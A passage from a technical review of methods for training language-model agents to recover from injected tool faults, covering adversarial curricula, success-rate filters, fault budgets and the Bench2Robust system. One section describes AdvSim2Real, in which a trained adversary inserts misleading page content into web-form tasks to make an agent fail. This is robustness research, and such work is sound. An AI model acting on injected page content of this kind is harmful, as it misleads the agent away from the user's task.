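Mediratta and colleagues kept the learned adversary and tried to make its training more stable. They found that it often narrowed its choices to a few designs too early, so they added a bonus for varied behaviour to the rewards of all three players. They also had the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which has usually solved the task if the regret is high. They trained agents on mazes with only 25 blocks and tested them on 12 others, with five training runs per method and 100 attempts per run:

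| Method | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with the variety bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Imitation helped only when combined with the bonus. On the harder racing tracks, PAIRED with the bonus and with each agent imitating the other beat Robust PLR. When the number of blocks in the training mazes varied from 0 to 60, the bonus worked best without imitation. Which repair helps therefore depends on the environment, and a developer would have to test them again for tool faults. On the human-designed mazes, original PAIRED solved Labyrinth 27% of the time and Maze 0%, both lower than in the 2020 study, though these agents had trained with half as many blocks.

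Yuan and colleagues drop regret altogether. Their method, PACE, lets the agent attempt an environment, makes a trial update, and scores the environment by how far the agent's parameters moved:

score = ‖*θ*_new − *θ*_old‖² / *α*

Here *θ* is the parameters before and after the update, and *α* is the step size. If the update follows the direction that raises the return fastest, this score approximates the improvement from that one step. The researchers offer the derivation as motivation because real training updates are more complicated.

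The researchers trained agents on random mazes, with ten runs per method, and tested them on 12 human-designed mazes. They compared the methods by interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, to limit the effect of extreme runs. PACE reached 96.4%, against 80.8% for the best of the replay methods and random generation. In Craftax, a more complex exploration game, PACE reached 0.694 against 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The researchers left out PAIRED because its extra agents make the computation very different, so the results don't show how PACE compares with a learned adversary.

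PACE would treat fault B differently depending on the training algorithm. With group-relative training, B produces no update and scores zero, as it should. With a learned value estimate, B's failures still move the parameters, and PACE gives B credit for movement that is only noise.

### A minimum return instead of a gap

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) presents FARR, a method that separates whether a task is possible from how hard it is. A setting is feasible if some policy can reach an average return of at least *λ*, a threshold the developer chooses. The adversary gets its usual reward for lowering the protagonist's return in a feasible setting and receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible one.

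In their example, a robot must fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot loses points if it tries and fails. A minimax adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. With the penalty, the adversary uses the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to fetch the bowl.

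Suppose a developer sets *λ* to 0.5 in the exchange task and uses the stronger agent to test feasibility. Fault B is then infeasible, and FARR's adversary chooses C because the protagonist does worse after C than after A. A regret adversary also chooses C, but the two can differ. If the stronger agent succeeded 60% of the time after some other fault and the protagonist 20%, the regret would be 0.4, less than C's, so a regret adversary would keep choosing C. FARR's adversary would switch to the new fault, because the protagonist's 20% success rate is lower than its 30% after C. FARR's adversary would also keep choosing a fault that the protagonist already handles as well as any agent can, provided no other feasible fault lowered the protagonist's return further.

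Lanier and colleagues claim that FARR produces more robust agents than regret does, and they tested this in two kinds of environment. In one, an agent looks for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. It loses a point per step until it reaches the goal, and 15 points if it steps into the lava, which ends the episode. The adversary can hide the goal in the lava. The minimax agent learned to jump into the lava immediately, because searching only lost more points. The regret adversary mostly chose reachable goals but still put some in the lava.

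That result limits the claim that a regret adversary gets no reward for impossible tasks. When the goal is in the lava, every outcome is a failure, but an agent that jumps in at once loses fewer points than one that searches first, and the difference counts as regret. Regret also arises in the exchange task if the agent gets half a point for stopping correctly after fault B. A protagonist that carries on then has a regret of 0.5, which gives the adversary an incentive to choose B. Unlike a minimax adversary, it loses that incentive once the protagonist learns to stop, because 0.5 is the best achievable return after B.

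The other tests used three simulated robots, each at three values of *λ*, with the adversary choosing how strongly sideways forces pushed them. FARR gave the highest worst-case return over the feasible settings, but the test favours FARR because that return is what it optimises. Regret did adequately in some cases, such as the hopping robot at the highest *λ*, and poorly in others. A developer who wants broad competence might still prefer regret, as Lanier and colleagues acknowledge.

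FARR also needs a lot of computation, because it trains a separate evaluation agent for every setting the adversary considers. It finds new settings by random search, which Lanier and colleagues note as a limitation. With pass-or-fail rewards, *λ* plays the same role as the level *q* in the definition of recoverability, but FARR's test is more lenient because it leaves out the look-alike situations. An evaluation agent that trains only on fault C can learn to confirm after every timeout, and one that trains only on wrong sizes can learn to choose the other size. FARR would therefore count the undetectable wrong size as feasible and keep training the protagonist on it.

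### When the adversary picks a moment

The definitions in the 2020 paper allow the settings to change at every time step, so in principle regret covers faults that occur partway through an episode. But both agents must face the same problem, and they may not if the adversary times the fault by call number. Suppose it loses the response to the fifth call. A protagonist that has made no mistakes places the new order on its fifth call, so the lost response causes fault C. An antagonist that has repeated the stock check is only cancelling the old order on its fifth call, and a lost response there is much easier to handle. The antagonist's success is therefore no evidence that an agent can recover from C.

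The adversary could instead attach the fault to an event, such as the first attempt to place an order. Both agents then face a lost order response, but they may have different numbers of calls left. A protagonist that has wasted three calls has two left and must guess whether the order went through, while an efficient antagonist has five left and can check. The regret then mixes the effect of the wasted calls with the difficulty of the recovery.

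The antagonist might also never reach the faulty step. In the version of the shop that has a tool for swapping orders, an antagonist that uses the tool never places a separate order. It succeeds, the protagonist fails, and the adversary earns full regret. The antagonist's success shows that the task was solvable, but not that an agent could recover from the fault once the old order is gone.

The comparison is cleaner if the antagonist takes over the protagonist's run. The training program saves the shop's data and the transcript at the moment of the fault, and the antagonist continues with the same history and the same number of calls left. The regret then estimates what the protagonist could still have achieved from its own position. If the protagonist had used so many calls that even fault A was unrecoverable, the antagonist would fail too, and the adversary would get no reward. Comparing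 whole episodes would reward the adversary for that fault, since an antagonist starting afresh wouldn't have wasted the calls.

Taking over a run also makes the crude form of collusion harder, because the adversary has already chosen the fault when the antagonist starts. It takes fewer calls too, at most five per attempt after fault C instead of ten. But the environment must allow exact copies of its state, and the antagonist has to work from a history it might never have produced itself. A strong antagonist may do worse from another agent's partial transcript than from its own, which would make some recoverable faults look unrecoverable.

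None of the regret methods described here has an adversary that times tool faults for a language-model agent. The closest is the web-form adversary of Hashmi and colleagues, which chooses when to introduce a disturbance but is rewarded for success flips (runs that succeed without the disturbance and fail with it) instead of regret.

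## Judging faults by the agent's own success rate

Training an antagonist takes extra compute, and the antagonist can mislead the adversary. Another family of methods takes less compute because it needs only the protagonist's success rate after a fault, *p*. These methods favour faults with intermediate values of *p*, because the task may be impossible if the protagonist never succeeds, and the protagonist has nothing left to learn from a fault if it always succeeds.

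### A reward that peaks at half

The best-known version pays the adversary

reward = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

which is 1 when the protagonist succeeds half the time and falls in a straight line to 0 at either end. In the exchange task it pays 0.2 for fault A, 0 for fault B and 0.6 for fault C, so the adversary chooses C. If the protagonist learns to check its orders after a timeout and its success rate after C climbs from 30% to 50%, the reward for C rises to 1. By 80% it has dropped to 0.4, and the adversary has reason to look for another fault.

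The formula comes from R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions and another answers them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes *p* in R-Zero as the share of attempts that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. That definition is unsafe for faults. If the protagonist responded to fault B by inventing one of two order numbers, each half the time, *p* would be ½ and the adversary would earn the full reward for an impossible task. Hashmi and colleagues use the formula in their web-form system but take *p* from a judge's verdict on whether each run completed its task.

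It isn't obvious that the reward should peak at a 50% success rate. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains a model to plant bugs in software and a model to repair them. The bug planter's reward rises as the repair rate falls, but turns negative if no attempt succeeds. With eight repair attempts per bug, its expected reward peaks at a repair rate of about 20%, because at lower rates all eight attempts fail too often. *SPICE* (2025) compared four rewards for a model that writes reasoning problems: the failure rate, a fixed reward for any problem solved sometimes but not always, R-Zero's formula, and a reward based on the variance of the results. The variance-based reward performed best on every measure. For pass-or-fail results, variance also peaks at a 50% success rate.

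However, a success rate near half doesn't mean there is anything to learn. With the undetectable wrong size in the order lookup, the protagonist succeeds half the time however long it trains, so the adversary keeps earning the maximum reward of 1. The adversary can also create the randomness itself if it is allowed to choose between fault B and no fault with equal probability in each attempt. The protagonist then succeeds in 47.5% of attempts and the adversary earns 0.95, although the protagonist learns nothing about recovery. The training program can prevent this by making the adversary commit to one fault before the attempts begin, but that doesn't help with the wrong size.

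*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes R-Zero's formula for measuring how confused a model is, since a confusing question may not need a tool or improve the model's use of one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the answering model disagree. The bonus wouldn't expose the wrong size either, since versions that guess will also disagree.

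### Discarding tasks with no successes or no failures

Developers can also filter tasks by success rate, running the agent several times on each task and discarding those it always or never solves. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, kept the 2,699 tasks that an agent solved one to three times in four trials. *sGPO* (2026) uses eight attempts per problem, removes problems with a success rate above 75%, and takes those with no successes out of the main training set. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as useful if the agent solves it one to three times in eight.

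Assuming independent attempts, the table shows how often each rule would keep the exchange task's faults and a harder fault from which the protagonist recovers 10% of the time.

| Successes required | Used by | A (90%) | B (0%) | C (30%) | Harder fault (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 of 4 | *LEGO-RL* | 34% | 0% | 75% | 34% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | *sGPO* | 19% | 0% | 94% | 57% |
| 1 to 3 of 8 | Wolf and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 75% | 56% |

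Every rule excludes B, but each also discards the harder fault at least 43% of the time. That is the probability of eight failures in a row at a 10% success rate (0.9⁸). To see how little eight failures prove, find the success rate at which they would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.31

Eight failures in a row therefore rule out only success rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence, so Fault C's 30% is still possible. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At up to ten calls per attempt, 299 attempts could take nearly 3,000 calls to judge one fault.

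Even a success rate of zero describes only the current agent. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), every standard training method tested failed on a graph path-finding task. The task was solvable, and changing the mix of training data got learning started. The success rate also depends on the limits set for each attempt. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the maximum response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) cut the share of problems that counted as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%, with no change to the model. A limit on an agent's tool calls has the same effect.

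A zero-success filter never keeps an impossible fault, but it discards many hard, solvable ones, and the agent may have the most to learn from these. If the filter runs only once, before training, the agent never sees those faults again, even after it becomes able to recover from them. Training without a filter has a milder form of this bias. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update.

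*CoScale-RL* (2026) proposes making more attempts as a remedy. At a 10% success rate, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure rises from 57% with eight attempts to 97% with 32. The larger group takes four times as much compute, but far less of it is wasted.

Another remedy is to put some unsolved tasks back into training. *sGPO* mixes a fraction of them into every phase so that the model keeps searching for solutions. This is riskier with injected faults because the unsolved pool also contains the impossible ones. If the adversary offers B and the harder fault equally often, B makes up 70% of the faults with eight failures. The developer would do better to retest unsolved faults later, when the agent has improved, or to have a stronger agent attempt them.

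An agent can also fail every attempt at a task because of problems in the environment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists inaccessible websites, overly strict memory and time limits, and problems with the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works) among the causes of tasks looking harder than they are. *LEGO-RL* excludes runs that ended in an infrastructure failure from training, but keeps runs in which the agent ran out of turns. A developer who injects faults needs to record which failures were deliberate, or a rule like *LEGO-RL*'s could discard the runs that the training was meant to produce.

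### Success flips

The success rate after a fault depends on the task's difficulty as well as the fault's effect. If the protagonist completes a task only half the time with working tools, a fault that does nothing still earns the full reward for a half-solved task. Rewarding success flips isolates the fault's effect, because it counts only runs that succeeded without the fault.

Hashmi and colleagues' system, AdvSim2Real, uses both ideas. It trains three copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model. One writes tasks, one is the adversary, and one is the agent that fills in web forms. A larger model simulates the web pages, and another judges whether each run completed its task. Neither changes during training.

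Stage 1 has no adversary. The task writer proposes a goal and a starting page, and the agent attempts each task six times. The writer earns the half-solved reward, minus a penalty for tasks that resemble its others, but earns nothing if all six attempts fail. The agent then trains on fresh tasks, and tasks near a 50% success rate count most in its updates. Aiming for a 50% success rate didn't reliably produce mixed results. In the first agent update of one recorded run, all the attempts in 178 of 300 groups earned the same reward, so the agent learned nothing from those groups.

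In stage 2 the task writer stays fixed, and each round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts new tasks, and the program selects those it solves at least half the time.
2. The agent attempts each selected task six more times without interference. The program saves these clean runs and drops any task with no success among them.
3. The adversary proposes misleading page content and the step at which it should appear.
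4. The program replays each clean run with that content added, and the agent continues with the actions it has left.
5. The adversary is paid for success flips.
6. The agent trains on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and undisturbed tasks, in target shares of 50%, 25% and 25%.

The payment in step 5 is

reward = (successful clean runs that now fail) / (successful clean runs) − penalty for repetition

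A flip counts only if an automatic check finds the requested content on the page. Both stages ran for three rounds, and the researchers then tested the agent on 150 separate form-filling tasks. The figures are the percentages of tasks the judge marked complete.

| Agent | No attack | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After stage 1 | 79.33% | 54.34% | not tested |
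| After stage 2 | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

Two thirds of the gain under the learned adversaries came in stage 1, before the agent had trained on any misleading content. But stage 1 doesn't seem essential to robustness. When the researchers skipped it and ran stage 2 from the start, the agent reached 57.04% under attack, almost the same as with both stages, and 76.67% without an attack. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the success-flip reward, because no experiment replaced it with a plain reward for failure.

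The results also depend on the simulator and the judge. In a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form, success rose from 25.56% to 44.44% over stage 1. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the stage 2 agents there. The judge sometimes accepted wrong sums, and in one task passed all six attempts despite incorrect totals. The reported averages come from repeated tests of a single trained agent, so they don't show how much results would differ with a second training run.

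An attacked run and an undisturbed run can end differently by chance. Hashmi and colleagues compared 9,449 pairs of attacked and undisturbed test runs, each pair on the same task. Only the undisturbed run succeeded in 29.1% of pairs, and only the attacked run succeeded in 5.5%. Since the attacks are unlikely to have helped, the 5.5% indicates how often results change by chance. Replaying a saved run during training reduces this noise, because both versions share everything up to the chosen step.

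#### What the flip leaves out

The success flip compares the faulted run with a clean one. It takes no account of what the agent could still have achieved after the fault. If the protagonist in the exchange task attempts each version independently, the chance of a flip is the clean success rate multiplied by the failure rate under the fault:

| Fault | Chance of a success flip | Share of successful clean runs that flip |
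|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67 | 0.7 |

Fault B scores highest by either measure. The right-hand column corresponds to the reward that Hashmi and colleagues use, and its values are identical to what a minimax adversary earns. The protagonist nearly always completes the exchange when no fault is injected, so requiring a flip excludes few unrelated failures. The same could happen in AdvSim2Real, because Hashmi and colleagues don't check whether the task is still feasible after an injection. The adversary would then keep earning the maximum reward for attacks that teach the agent nothing.

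A developer could give the adversary no reward when every replayed run fails. With six successful clean runs to replay, the expected reward would then be 0.10 for A, 0 for B and 0.58 for C, so the adversary would choose C. The harder fault with the 10% success rate would earn only 0.37, because all six replays would fail 53% of the time. This change removes the reward for the impossible fault but has the same bias against hard ones.

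### One verified success from any solver

A single verified success by any agent proves that a task can be done, whereas eight failures prove little. *CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to terminal tasks, in which an agent works on a computer by typing commands. A model researches a real engineering problem, then writes the instructions, starting files and tests. The tests must fail at the start, and the model must be able to solve its own task. Because the model built the task, its success shows that a solution works, but not that an agent new to the task could find one.

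Other models, called solvers, then attempt the task from the instructions alone. In one version, three different models try it, and the task qualifies if at least one passes and at least one fails. The contrastive version uses a stronger and a weaker model, and the task qualifies only if the stronger passes and the weaker fails. If the task doesn't qualify, the author reads the solvers' transcripts, revises the task and tries again, for up to 50 rounds.

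In the exchange task, with the protagonist as the weaker model, the contrastive rule would accept fault C in 56% of rounds (0.8 × 0.7) and fault A in 10%. It would never accept fault B, however many rounds the developer allowed.

Each solver makes one attempt per round, of at most 100 steps and 30 minutes, so a contrastive task that needed every round could use 50 hours of solver time, though most need much less. Of the candidates in the contrastive version, 19% showed the desired result in the first round, 54% within five rounds and 93% within twenty, and the system eventually kept 96%. Meng and colleagues read this as evidence that revision corrects mismatched tasks, but repetition alone could produce a similar pattern. If every task had a constant 19% chance per round, 65% would qualify within five rounds and 98.5% within twenty. The researchers acknowledge that a single attempt per solver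 is an unreliable measure, and that repeated attempts would take more compute.

Their training results are better evidence. They built four sets of 1,300 tasks from the same starting ideas, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful solutions to each set, and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard set of terminal tasks. The model scored 17.60% after training on tasks written with no solver feedback and 23.97% when the task author saw one solver's results but had no target. It scored 29.21% with three solvers and 30.71% with the contrastive pair. Training on the full collection of 5,431 tasks raised the same model's score from 7.87% to 31.84% and a newer model's from 35.58% to 47.57%. In a reinforcement learning test on smaller sets, the filtered tasks also generally gave higher accuracy.

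The transcripts also show why a success rate of zero can be misleading. All three solvers failed a task that asked them to compare two customer databases, because the instructions didn't say whether a new column counted as a change to every customer's record. After the author clarified the rule, two of the three passed. In another task, the stronger model failed because the tests rejected a valid way of encrypting a password store. A developer who sees only failures after a tool fault should check the instructions and the checker before concluding that the fault is unrecoverable.

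### Cheap probes in place of solver runs

Every method so far runs an agent many times to judge one candidate. Wolf and colleagues try to predict the result instead. Their system, PROPEL, trains a model to write tasks, and a probe scores each task. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers first have an agent attempt a large batch of tasks, then train the probe to recognise those it solved in one to three of eight attempts. During the task writer's training, the probe's score replaces the agent's attempts. The activations come from a frozen copy of the original model, so the task writer can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

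On puzzles that ask the agent to work out a program from examples, running the agent directly used 53,664 attempts and raised the share of tasks in the target range from about 10% to 14.0%. PROPEL used 22,592 attempts, all before the task writer's training began, and reached 20.0%. For software tasks, in which the writer plants bugs in working code, the share in the target range rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on unfamiliar projects. These tasks used three attempts per bug instead of eight, and one or two successes counted as on target. The software result comes from a single run, and the share of valid bugs fell from 83.6% to 75.1%.

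The individual probes were weak, with balanced accuracy between 59% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Training against one probe also made the puzzles less varied, raising the share about sorting from 32% to 74%. Using the lower score of two probes reduced that share only to 69%. The reported gains are in the share of suitable tasks, not in what an agent learns from them. The probe also stays fixed, while an agent's target range shifts as it improves during training.

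A probe for faults would read the transcript up to the proposed fault and predict the protagonist's chance of recovery. It would inherit the errors in its training labels. If those labels came from eight attempts per fault, they would mark the harder fault as a bad choice at least 43% of the time. The probe might still be more accurate than its labels if similar faults elsewhere had produced successes.

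### Self-play with an outside check

When software can solve a task exactly, the developer doesn't need to infer feasibility from success rates. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, train one 8-billion-parameter model in two roles. As proposer, it writes optimisation problems, such as how to meet demand at the lowest cost, along with their mathematical form and code. As solver, it is given only the description in words and must reconstruct the mathematics. Software such as Gurobi computes the correct answer, and the proposer gets no reward if the problem is infeasible or has no finite optimum.

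The program still discards problems that the model solves in none or all of several attempts, even though the unsolved ones are known to have answers. It does this for efficiency, since a group of failures gives no signal. To counter the bias towards easy problems among the remaining problems, it draws 50% of the training sample from those solved at most 25% of the time, 30% from the middle and 20% from the easiest. It also takes a fifth of the sample from a store of past problems, whose difficulty it updates as the model improves.

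The model averaged 81.6% across six sets of test problems, compared with 75.1% without training as proposer and 72.9% without the store. Jiang and colleagues also found that rewarding the proposer for the structure of its problems, such as how strongly the constraints interact, worked better than rewarding it based on success rates. This suggests that the success rate is more useful for discarding bad tasks than for guiding a model towards good ones, at least in a field where structure is easy to measure.

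### Faults inside an episode

Of the methods in this section, only the success flip has a published test with a disturbance at a chosen step of an episode, and that disturbance was misleading page content, not a broken tool. Hashmi and colleagues applied the half-solved reward to whole tasks in stage 1, not to the attacks. The filters, *CalibForge*, PROPEL and the self-play system were also tested on whole tasks. The planted bugs are the closest to tool faults, but they are already in the code when the agent starts work.

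*Agent-Reflex* injects tool failures during episodes and keeps a disturbed task only if it has a recovery that a program can verify. This tests whether the task is recoverable, regardless of how often the current agent succeeds.

To judge mid-episode faults by success rate, the training program should count only runs in which the fault occurred. It should also start every attempt from a saved copy of the same run, as in the regret comparison where the antagonist takes over from the protagonist.

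## Limits on which faults may occur, how many and how close together

All the methods so far judge a fault by what happens when some agent meets it, which takes many runs. A developer can also restrict the fault generator in advance at almost no cost. There are five main kinds of rule:

- a fault budget, which is the maximum number or severity of faults in one episode;
- a cap on how many times in a row one tool may fail;
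- a cooldown, which is the minimum number of steps between one fault and the next;
- a closing stretch at the end of the episode with no faults;
- a ban on blocking every route to the goal.

The same kinds of rules can limit a random fault generator or a learned adversary. They need to be tighter for the adversary, because training steers it towards harmful faults that the rules fail to exclude, while a random generator produces such faults only occasionally.

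### How many faults an episode can absorb

Let *H* be the number of calls an episode allows, *L* the number the task needs, and *c* the extra calls it takes to recover from one fault. After *F* faults, an agent that makes no mistakes of its own needs *L* + *cF* calls, so it can finish only if

*F* ≤ (*H* − *L*) / *c*

The numerator is the number of spare calls. The exchange task allows ten calls and needs six, which leaves four spare. That is enough for four faults if each uses one call, or two if each uses two.

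Random faults often exceed this bound. Suppose every call in the exchange task has a 40% chance of timing out without taking effect, and a retry is always possible. An agent that retries needs six successes in ten calls and gets them 63% of the time. No agent could finish the other 37% of episodes. If at most four faults could occur, every episode would be solvable.

Some faults take more calls to recover from than others. A timeout at the stock check takes one retry. A timeout at step 5 takes one call if the order arrived, because the agent only has to look it up, and two if it didn't, because the agent must also order again. The agent can't tell these cases apart in advance, so a careful developer would count two calls for any timeout at step 5 and keep the total for all faults within the four spare calls.

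The bound also assumes that the agent never wastes a call. In the next table, each undisturbed call instead has a fixed chance of being wasted, and each fault uses up one call.

| Faults in the episode | Success if 10% of calls are wasted | Success if 25% of calls are wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 68% |
| 3 | 85% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

An adversary rewarded for failure would use its whole fault budget in every episode. With a budget of four faults, the more careful agent would succeed about half the time, which is the success rate at which it learns most. The careless agent would learn more with a budget of three. The best budget therefore depends on the agent and has to change as the agent improves.

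A fixed budget doesn't adjust to how the episode is going. An agent that reaches step 5 after wasting three calls has one spare call left, so a single timeout there can be unrecoverable even if it is the first fault of the episode. A stricter program would recalculate the bound before each call and allow a fault only if the calls left afterwards cover both the recovery and the rest of the task. A developer can estimate how many calls the rest of the task takes from a recorded successful run.

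With recalculation, an agent that wastes calls meets fewer faults. One that repeated the order lookup four times at the start would meet none, and training might reinforce the habit. A small penalty for extra calls would counter this.

### Spacing the faults

If a cooldown guarantees *m* undisturbed calls after every fault, an episode can contain at most *H* / (*m* + 1) faults, rounded up. For the exchange task, a cooldown of two calls allows at most four faults, and a cooldown of four calls allows at most two. The spare calls are just enough for four faults that use one call each, or two faults that use two calls each. In this task, a separate budget is therefore unnecessary with a two-call cooldown if each fault uses one call, and with a four-call cooldown if each fault uses two.

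A cooldown adapts to task length better than a budget does. In a task that needs 60 calls and allows 100, a budget of four faults would hardly test the agent. A cooldown of two calls would allow up to 34 faults, which the 40 spare calls would still cover if each fault used up one call.

However, a cooldown also prevents faults during recovery. After fault C, where the shop places the order but the response is lost, the agent can still finish after two failed order lookups. With a cooldown of two calls, its first lookup always works, so it never practises the harder but still recoverable case where lookups fail.

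A cap on consecutive failures guarantees only that a retry will eventually work. If a tool can fail at most twice in a row, the third attempt succeeds. But without a budget for total faults, each of the six steps in the exchange could fail twice, adding twelve calls.

A fault-free closing stretch protects an agent that is running late. If the last three of the ten calls are free of faults, a timeout at step 5 can come no later than the seventh call, which leaves the agent the three calls it needs to look up the orders, place one if necessary and confirm. The stretch doesn't help an agent that falls behind earlier. If the stock check times out at the sixth call, the agent still needs five calls and has only four.

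Counting the stretch back from the call limit also doesn't protect the actual end of the task. A clean run of the exchange finishes at the sixth call, so a false success message for the confirmation would still be allowed. To exclude it, the developer has to attach the rule to the confirmation tool instead of a call number.

### A permanent fault within the budget

Fault B, in which ordering fails permanently after the old order is gone, makes the exchange impossible on its own. No number of calls can recover from it, so *c* is infinite and the bound allows no such faults. A budget that only counts faults would allow one, and a minimax adversary with a budget of one would always choose B.

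A developer might count every failed call instead. With a cap of two consecutive failures, the ordering tool would work on the third attempt, and the agent could finish the exchange in eight calls. But B would no longer be a permanent fault. A generator that follows this rule can't produce any permanent faults, including those the agent could handle by switching tools.

The alternative is to count a permanent fault once and allow it only while another route to the goal is open. In the original shop, this rules out a permanent ordering failure. If the shop also has a tool that swaps one order for another, the generator may disable ordering as long as the old order still exists. The program must therefore check which routes are open when the fault occurs.

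Checking that a route to success exists isn't always enough. Suppose the ordering tool is down from the start of the episode. The fault passes the check because the agent can still complete the task through the swap tool. But the agent first calls the ordering tool at step 5, after the cancellation, and nothing warns it earlier. By then it can't recover, even though the task was solvable at the start. A developer can avoid this by making the failure visible before the agent commits itself, for example in the response to the stock check.

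### Retrying, switching and stopping in Bench2Robust

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues built this distinction between temporary and permanent faults into their training system, Bench2Robust. The program first assigns each training episode to one of three scenarios. In the retry scenario, no tool that the task needs fails permanently. In the switch scenario, one tool fails permanently and another can do the same job. In the impossible scenario, every route fails permanently. The program then handles each tool call as follows:

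1. If the scenario blocks this tool, return a failure message and don't run the tool.
2. Otherwise, check whether the episode has had fewer than five random faults and this tool has failed fewer than two times in a row.
3. If so, draw an outcome at random, with a 60% chance of no fault.
4. If the outcome is one of six explicit errors, return the error and don't run the tool.
5. If the outcome is one of three silent faults, run the tool and alter its response.

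Blocked calls don't count towards the limits in step 2, so a permanent fault stays permanent and a random one never lasts more than two calls. An unlucky series of timeouts therefore can't block a tool permanently and turn a retry episode into an impossible one.

The limits look reasonable by the spare-call bound. Training allowed 25 steps per episode, and the untrained model averaged 11.9 steps on undisturbed tasks, so five faults fit if recovery from each takes no more than about 2.6 steps. The five-fault budget is also tight enough to matter, because without it, about a third of episodes with twelve tool calls would have more than five faults at a 40% fault rate.

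For the retail tasks, the researchers added five tools that give the agent another way to get the same information, such as finding a product by name instead of by its number. All five only read data, so the agent can switch to them at any point, and a cancellation rarely closes off this route.

An explicit error in Bench2Robust always means that the call had no effect, so retrying is safe. This guarantee excludes faults like C, as the researchers acknowledge. Their recovery instructions tell the agent to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. In the exchange task, an agent that did this after fault C would order a second replacement.

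#### Reward and curriculum

A completed task earns a reward of 1, reduced by 0.02 for every turn beyond twelve, down to a minimum of 0.3. A failed task earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Three identical calls halve the reward, and four cancel it. This repetition penalty conflicts with the cap on consecutive failures, because an agent that meets two timeouts in a row and succeeds on the third identical call has made the best use of the cap but loses half its reward.

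The researchers introduced the scenarios gradually:

| Phase | Random faults allowed | Retry episodes | Switch episodes | Impossible episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Training moved to the next phase when the agent met certain targets, such as switching tools often enough. The agent earned no reward for stopping correctly, but the share of episodes in which it handed the task to a human rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after the impossible scenario appeared. The researchers treat this as a diagnostic because it doesn't show whether the agent stopped at the right times.

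Each training group contained sixteen attempts at a task, eight clean and eight disturbed, and the program compared all sixteen with one another. Impossible episodes would therefore add the noise described earlier, which arises whenever attempts in one group have different faults.

#### Results on new tasks

Random attempts by the untrained model rarely contained enough successful recoveries to learn from, even though the scenarios made recovery possible. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a block of text to the prompt during training, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists which tools can replace which, gives rules for retrying and checking, and estimates how often past episodes succeeded after each type of error. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model with and without this text on 402 retail tasks that it hadn't trained on:

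| Version of the model | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with recovery text | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with recovery text | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, training alone added 6.3 percentage points, the text alone added 16.8, and training added 3.9 on top of the text. Success on undisturbed tasks hardly changed. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with smaller gains from the text.

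The text also benefited from information that is often unavailable outside a benchmark. After each test episode, the program updated its estimates using the benchmark's success or failure result for the agent.

The trained agent's skills transferred only weakly. Without the text, it gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate benchmark of function calls, and its gain on telecom tasks was within the noise. The researchers trained each model only once, so the repeated tests don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

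They also tested the models under different limits:

| Maximum random faults | Maximum in a row for one tool | Untrained | Trained, with recovery text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

The trained system kept most of its advantage when the limits were looser than in training. The two-point difference between the last two rows is small, and the test used a single set of random draws. The researchers changed the limits only for testing, so the table doesn't show which limits are best for training. They also didn't train a model without the limits or without the scenarios, so we don't know how much of the trained model's gain came from controlling recoverability.

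### How database simulators keep failures survivable

Developers of distributed databases faced a similar problem earlier. A distributed database keeps copies of its data on several machines so it can keep running when some fail. Developers test it in a simulator that runs all the machines in one program and makes them crash, lose messages or damage stored data. They would learn nothing about the database by crashing every machine at once, since no design survives that.

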